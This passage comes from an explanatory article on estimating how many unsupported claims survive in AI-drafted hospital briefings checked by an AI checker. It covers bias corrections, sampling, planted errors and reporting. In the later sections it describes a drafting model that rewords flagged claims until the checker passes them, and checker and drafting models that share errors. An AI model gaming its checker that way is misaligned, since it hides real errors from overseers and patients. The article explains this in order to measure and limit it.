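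When unsupported claims are rare, the estimate of their share depends heavily on the false rejection rate. If the hospital's checker flags 10 percent of supported claims instead of 11, the estimate rises from 5 to 6.7 percent. An error of one percentage point in the share of unsupported claims the checker catches changes the estimate by less than 0.1 points. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest, where a model labels content that may break the site's rules. If 0.1 percent of views go to rule-breaking content and the model wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, about half of its flags are false. They suggest applying the correction once the false flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, and the hospital's false rejection rate is 80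 percent of its measured rate.

The correction cannot help if the checking process never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers found 23 defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the AI judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate did not use these notes. The hospital should therefore measure errors at the end of the whole process, because problems the checker flags may still not reach anyone.

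#### Uncertainty in the checker's own rates

The hospital can only estimate its checker's rates, using claims that reviewers have already labelled as supported or unsupported. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. With *n* claims checked, *m*₀ supported reference claims and *m*₁ unsupported ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

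[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − π)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + π²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*s* − *f*)²

The 95 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance, with small adjustments for small samples. Suppose the hospital tested its checker on 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims. The interval for the base rate is about 1 to 9 percent if the hospital treats the resulting rates as exact, but 0 to 16 percent if it includes their uncertainty. Running the checker on more claims reduces only the first term of the variance, so the interval would stay wide even with a million claims.

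Most of the uncertainty comes from the false rejection rate, so supported reference claims are more useful than unsupported ones for estimating the base rate. With 185 supported claims and 15 unsupported ones, the upper limit falls from 16 to 14 percent. But the residual error rate depends on how often the checker misses unsupported claims, and 15 are too few to measure that. If the checker missed 5 of the 15, its false acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 58 percent.

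The formula also treats claims as independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study that applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to AI reviews of 82 papers, accounted for clustering by resampling whole papers 10,000 times. Each time, it redrew the checker's error rates and recalculated the estimate. The hospital could do the same with whole briefings.

Sometimes an organisation only needs to know whether the base rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert that limit into a flag rate, then lower the flag rate to allow for chance. Suppose the hospital will accept a drafting model only if fewer than 10 percent of its claims are unsupported. A base rate of 10 percent would produce a flag rate of 16.6 percent. If the hospital knew the checker's rates exactly and accepted a 5 percent risk of wrongly passing a model, it could pass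 any model with a flag rate below 14.7 percent, including this one at 13.8 percent. If the checker's rates are estimated from 200 claims, the flag-rate limit drops to 11.5 percent and the model fails, although its real base rate is 5 percent.

#### Other estimators

If reviewers label a random sample of the current documents, the hospital can combine their findings with the checker's flags in other ways. Suppose reviewers label 200 of the 1,000 claims and find 12 (6 percent) unsupported. The checker flags 15 percent of the same 200 claims, 9 percentage points more than the reviewers found, and 13.5 percent of the other 800.

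Prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts the excess from the flag rate, which gives 13.5 − 9 = 4.5 percent. A later version, PPI++, starts with the reviewers' 6 percent and adjusts it by only a fraction of the difference between the two flag rates. The best fraction for this checker is about 0.18, so the estimate is 6 + 0.18 × (13.5 − 15), or 5.7 percent.

The table applies variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) to the hospital's checker, assuming a true base rate of 5 percent and 200 labelled claims.

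| Method | What must be true | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' sample alone | The sample is random | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | The checker's error rates are the same on the reference claims and the new documents | ±9.1 points |
| PPI | The sample is random | ±5.2 points |
| PPI++ | The sample is random | ±2.9 points |

Two other methods, maximum likelihood and an estimator based on the efficient influence function, match PPI++ when samples are large. In a test on human votes between pairs of chatbots, with a tenth of the votes used as labels, all three methods gave 90 percent intervals 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were almost useless at 76 to 96 points wide, partly because the AI judges were not very good at predicting the votes.

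In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use the labelled sample to set limits on how good or bad the checker can plausibly be. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent, and by up to about 30 percent when they also grouped the outputs by the checker's confidence. The improvement was largest when there were few labels. If the limits are wrong, the estimate has a small bias.

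Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays unbiased when the reference claims have a different base rate from the new documents, as long as the checker's error rates are the same on both. PPI does not stay unbiased under these conditions. A hospital with only last year's labelled claims therefore has a reason to use Rogan-Gladen, but one that can label a fresh random sample should use PPI++.

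#### Whether the checker saves any labelling

In the table, the checker's judgments on 800 further claims reduce the margin only from 3.0 to 2.9 points. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives how many human labels a corrected judge needs to match the precision of a direct human audit. By this formula, the hospital would need about seven times as many labels to calibrate its checker for a Rogan-Gladen estimate as to audit the claims directly.

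Only 6 of 56 pairs of models needed fewer labels than a direct audit when one model judged the other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge would still have required four times as many labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 was right about 81 percent of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often as Claude Sonnet 5.

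A better checker could change this, and Lee and colleagues found one benchmark on which GPT-4.1 mini was already good enough. But with today's typical checker, the hospital should use the software to find errors and estimate how many there are from a random sample checked by people.

#### Comparing two drafting models

Reusing a checker's measured rates is riskiest when an organisation compares drafting models. Suppose the hospital tests a new model with a base rate of 4 percent, slightly lower than the old model's. The new model paraphrases more, so the checker wrongly flags 13 percent of its supported claims instead of 11. The flag rate is then 15.2 percent. Correcting this with the old rates gives a base rate of 7.4 percent, so the hospital would reject the better model.

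*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the worse one. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between the two values, with intervals, before trusting any comparison.

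### Measuring what got through

The most direct way to measure residual error is to have people check a random sample of the claims in finished documents. Suppose reviewers check 300 accepted claims and find no errors. If the true residual error rate were *r*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *r*)^300. That chance is 5 percent when *r* is about 1 percent, so the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 percent. When reviewers find no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of claims checked.

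In the example, where the true rate is 1.9 percent, reviewers would find about 6 unsupported claims among the 300, giving a confidence interval of 0.9 to 4.3 percent. Even if they found no errors in the sample, the residual error rate could still be 1 percent, which would give a 100-claim document a 63 percent chance of containing at least one error. To establish an upper limit of 0.1 percent, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 claims and find no errors.

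This method assumes that the sample is random and that reviewers recognise every unsupported claim in it. If they miss one in five, the upper limit when they find none rises from 1 to 1.25 percent. Because errors cluster within documents, checking three claims from each of 100 documents gives a better estimate of the overall rate than checking every claim in three documents.

#### Sampling more of the risky claims

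The hospital may want to check more of the claims about doses and side effects. It can do this without distorting the estimate if it records how many claims are in each group.

| Group of accepted claims | Number in the documents | Checked | Unsupported | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Other | 762 | 80 | 1 | 1.25% |

Reviewers found 4 errors in 80 claims sampled from a group of 100, and 1 error in 80 claims sampled from a group of 762. Weighting each group's error rate by its size gives a residual error rate of (100 × 5% + 762 × 1.25%) ÷ 862, or 1.7 percent. The unweighted rate, 5 errors in 160 claims or 3.1 percent, is too high because the smaller group has more errors and is overrepresented in the sample. The weighted estimate requires every claim to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. If reviewers check only high-risk claims, the sample provides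 no information about the rest.

The grouping does not have to be accurate. Choi and colleagues grouped answers by the model's stated confidence, which was often too high, and still estimated the model's true accuracy with almost no bias. How they divided the labels among the groups mattered more. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.6 points when every group got the same number and 2.5 points when larger groups got more. Most answers were in a few groups, so giving every group the same number wasted labels on the small ones.

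Dobi and colleagues use the same approach at Pinterest, where an automatic risk score affects which items enter the sample but never counts as a label. They warn that the labelling model's error rates may differ on high-risk items. The hospital should therefore measure its checker's error rates on claims drawn the same way as the claims it wants estimates for.

#### Planting known errors

An organisation can also insert errors on purpose and count how many its process catches. Suppose the hospital plants 20 errors in a draft, and its reviewers find 16 of them, or 80 percent, along with 12 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, those 12 are also about 80 percent of the total, so the draft had about 15 real errors and about 3 remain.

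Invented mistakes can be more obvious than real ones, so planted errors should copy mistakes that drafting models actually make. For the drug X briefing, the hospital could attach a readmission rate to the wrong group of patients, change "may be considered" to "should be offered", or add a claim about side effects. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on research manuscripts with 145 planted errors. Its error types are a useful model, and include a number in the abstract that contradicts the results and a finding reworded to sound stronger.

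Results by type of error are more useful than a total. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) describes a test in which a model checked a table of information that people had taken from ten sources, after researchers had added errors to it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four irrelevant passages. It missed all 40 errors created by swapping columns and rows, which attached real information to the wrong heading or source, and even cited page numbers as confirmation. Newer models may do better, but the hospital would want to know whether its own checker had this weakness.

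Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and confirm their removal before release.

#### Comparing two reviewers

Two people who check the same text separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, discusses a formula that the mathematician George Pólya suggested in 1975. If one reader finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, the total is approximately

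*e* ≈ *ab*/*c*

The formula works because the share of the first reader's errors that the second reader also found, *c*/*a*, estimates the share of all errors that the second reader found, *b*/*e*. If one reader finds 12 errors, another finds 8, and 6 of these are the same, the total is about 16. Together they found 14, so about 2 remain.

The formula is valid only if the reviewers miss errors independently, but some errors are easier for everyone to spot. Suppose a document has 8 obvious errors and 16 subtle ones. Each reviewer finds all 8 obvious errors and 4 subtle ones, but only 1 of the subtle errors is found by both. Each has then found 12 errors, 9 of them shared, so the formula gives an estimated total of 16. Together they found 15 different errors, so the estimate implies that 1 remains, when 9 do. The hospital should treat the estimate as a minimum, or apply the formula separately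 to obvious and subtle types of error.

### What makes these numbers wrong

#### Wrong reference labels

All of these methods depend on people labelling claims correctly, and small labelling mistakes can have large effects when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose reviewers label all 1,000 claims in the example, but wrongly mark 2 percent of the supported claims (19 claims) as unsupported and 5 of the 50 unsupported claims as supported. They then have 64 claims labelled unsupported, 19 of them wrongly. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the checker's, the checker will appear to catch only 50 percent of unsupported claims instead of 67 percent.

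Public benchmarks also have unreliable labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports ambiguous and wrong labels in fact-checking datasets, and *Verify with Caution* (2025) acknowledges that the labels in LLM-AggreFact may be inaccurate or ambiguous. In the AtomCite study, noisy labels reversed the ranking of systems.

Reviewers should re-examine the claims on which they disagreed with the checker. They should also re-examine a random sample of the claims on which they agreed with it, since the reviewers and the checker may both be wrong. Re-examining only the disagreements finds mistakes with little work, but every correction favours the checker. *Verifying the Verifiers* puts ambiguous claims in a separate dataset. The hospital could likewise report results with and without the claims on which its reviewers could not agree.

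#### Errors that models share

A checker tested on one model's mistakes may do worse on another's. The hospital's greatest risk is that its checker misreads sources in the same way as its drafting model, and so fails to flag the drafting model's errors.

There is good evidence that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if the models are accurate overall or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve.

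Choosing a checker from another company is sensible, but it may still make the same errors as the model that drafted the text. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten AI judges and found an average error correlation of 0.21. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between general-purpose models and decision models.

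A correlation of 0.21 between checkers' errors weakens a panel considerably. If two checkers each miss a third of unsupported claims and their errors are independent, about 11 percent of these claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.21, about 16 percent do. By the usual formula for averaging correlated measurements, ten checkers with this correlation provide about as much information as three or four independent ones.

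The hospital should test its checker on errors made by its own drafting model and repeat the test when either model changes. People should do the labelling, because an AI labeller might make the same errors.

#### Redrafting until the checker passes

Some systems, like the one in the cardiology study, redraft flagged claims until the checker passes them. This can defeat the check, because an unsupported claim gets another chance to pass each time the model rewords it. If the sources don't support "drug X prevents readmissions", the model may reword the claim until the checker accepts it.

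The table shows the worst case for the hospital's 1,000 claims. It assumes that rewording never fixes an unsupported claim or makes a supported one unsupported, and that the checker has the same chance of catching each new version.

| Rounds of redrafting | Claims still flagged | Unsupported claims accepted | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 138 | 16.5 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 34 | 28 | 2.9% |
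| 2 | 16 | 35 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 10 | 40 | 4.0% |

After three rounds of redrafting, the number of flags falls from 138 to 10, but the documents contain more than twice as many unsupported claims as they would if the hospital had deleted all the flagged claims at the start. Even if half of the rewrites fixed the error, about 24 unsupported claims would remain, compared with 16 or 17 after deletion. The drop in flags is therefore not evidence that redrafting worked, though redrafting may still be worthwhile because it keeps more of the supported claims.

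Redrafting also invalidates the Rogan-Gladen correction. The final flag rate of 1 percent is below the checker's false rejection rate of 11 percent, so the formula gives a negative base rate, which software would normally report as zero.

A panel of checkers only partly solves this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which studies AI outputs optimised to score well with automated judges, points out that disagreement between judges cannot reveal an error they all accept. It recommends measuring shared errors on the optimised outputs. The hospital should therefore check redrafted claims separately from first drafts and limit the number of redrafting rounds. It should also have people check a sample of the final text, and the drafting model should not redraft in response to their verdicts.

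### Two checkers on Reddit Answers

An audit of Reddit Answers, a service that answers questions by summarising comments from Reddit's forums, shows how much two checkers can disagree about the same text. In an appendix to *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) split some of the service's answers into claims and tested 2,000 of the claims. They compared each claim with the comments quoted in the answer, then with other comments listed as sources, and finally with the eight most similar comments that the answer had not used.

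One checker was a version of MiniCheck, and the other was GPT-4o mini with instructions to judge support.

| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| MiniCheck found no support | 28.8% |
| GPT-4o mini found no support | 11.0% |
| Neither found support | 8.7% |
| At least one found no support | 31.1% |

Agreement was moderate on quoted comments (0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but only 0.09 on comments that the answer had not used. Reddit Answers bases its claims on several heavily paraphrased comments, which makes it difficult to combine the support for a claim.

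The true rate could be below 8.7 percent or above 31.1 percent, because both checkers could have wrongly flagged some of the same claims and both could have missed others. Pólya's formula would give 36 percent, but it assumes that every flag is a real error. Goyal and colleagues rightly conclude that these measurements cannot identify the true rate.

MiniCheck's published accuracy is also not enough to determine the true share of unsupported claims. The cited balanced accuracy of 77.4 percent on LLM-AggreFact fixes Youden's J at 0.548 but not the false rejection rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction would turn the 28.8 percent of claims MiniCheck flagged into an estimate of 11 percent if it wrongly flagged 22.6 percent of supported claims, or 32 percent if it wrongly flagged 11 percent. MiniCheck's error rates on Reddit comments might also differ from those on LLM-AggreFact.

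The audit is more informative about which subjects are worst than about the overall rate. Answers about finance had the highest rate with both checkers, at 37.5 and 13.5 percent. This is reasonable evidence that finance deserves extra attention, unless both checkers have particular trouble with financial language. To estimate the overall rate, people would have to label a random sample of the 2,000 claims. A sample of 200 could give an estimate within about 5 points of the true rate.

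### What a report of error rates should state

A statement that a system is "98 percent accurate" could refer to the checker, the draft or the finished document. A useful report gives enough detail for readers to recalculate the main numbers. The table shows what the hospital might publish, using the earlier examples where possible.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Documents and claims | All briefings from one month; 1,000 claims, split by a stated method |
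| Process | Drafting model and checker, with versions; flagged claims deleted; no redrafting |
| False acceptance rate | 33% (33 of 100 unsupported reference claims; interval 25–43%) |
| False rejection rate | 11% (11 of 100 supported reference claims; interval 6–19%) |
| Reference labels | Two clinicians, who had not seen the checker's verdicts; their rate of agreement; how they settled disputes |
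| Flag rate | 13.8% |
| Base rate | 5% (Rogan-Gladen; interval 0–16%) |
| Residual error rate | 2% (6 of 300 randomly chosen accepted claims; interval 0.9–4.3%) |
| Documents with an error | 8 of 10 that reviewers checked in full |
| Errors by type and harm | Separate results for doses, quotations and causal claims |
| Known gaps | Omissions not measured |

The report should include the counts used to calculate the base rate and residual error rate, since "no errors found" means little if reviewers checked only 20 claims. If the hospital redrafts flagged claims, the report should also state the maximum number of redrafting rounds and give a separate residual error rate for the redrafted claims.

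A hospital that can make only one measurement should have clinicians check a random sample of claims from its finished briefings. The resulting error estimate does not depend on the checker's error rates, and it covers mistakes from every earlier step, including any that redrafting or human reviewers introduced.
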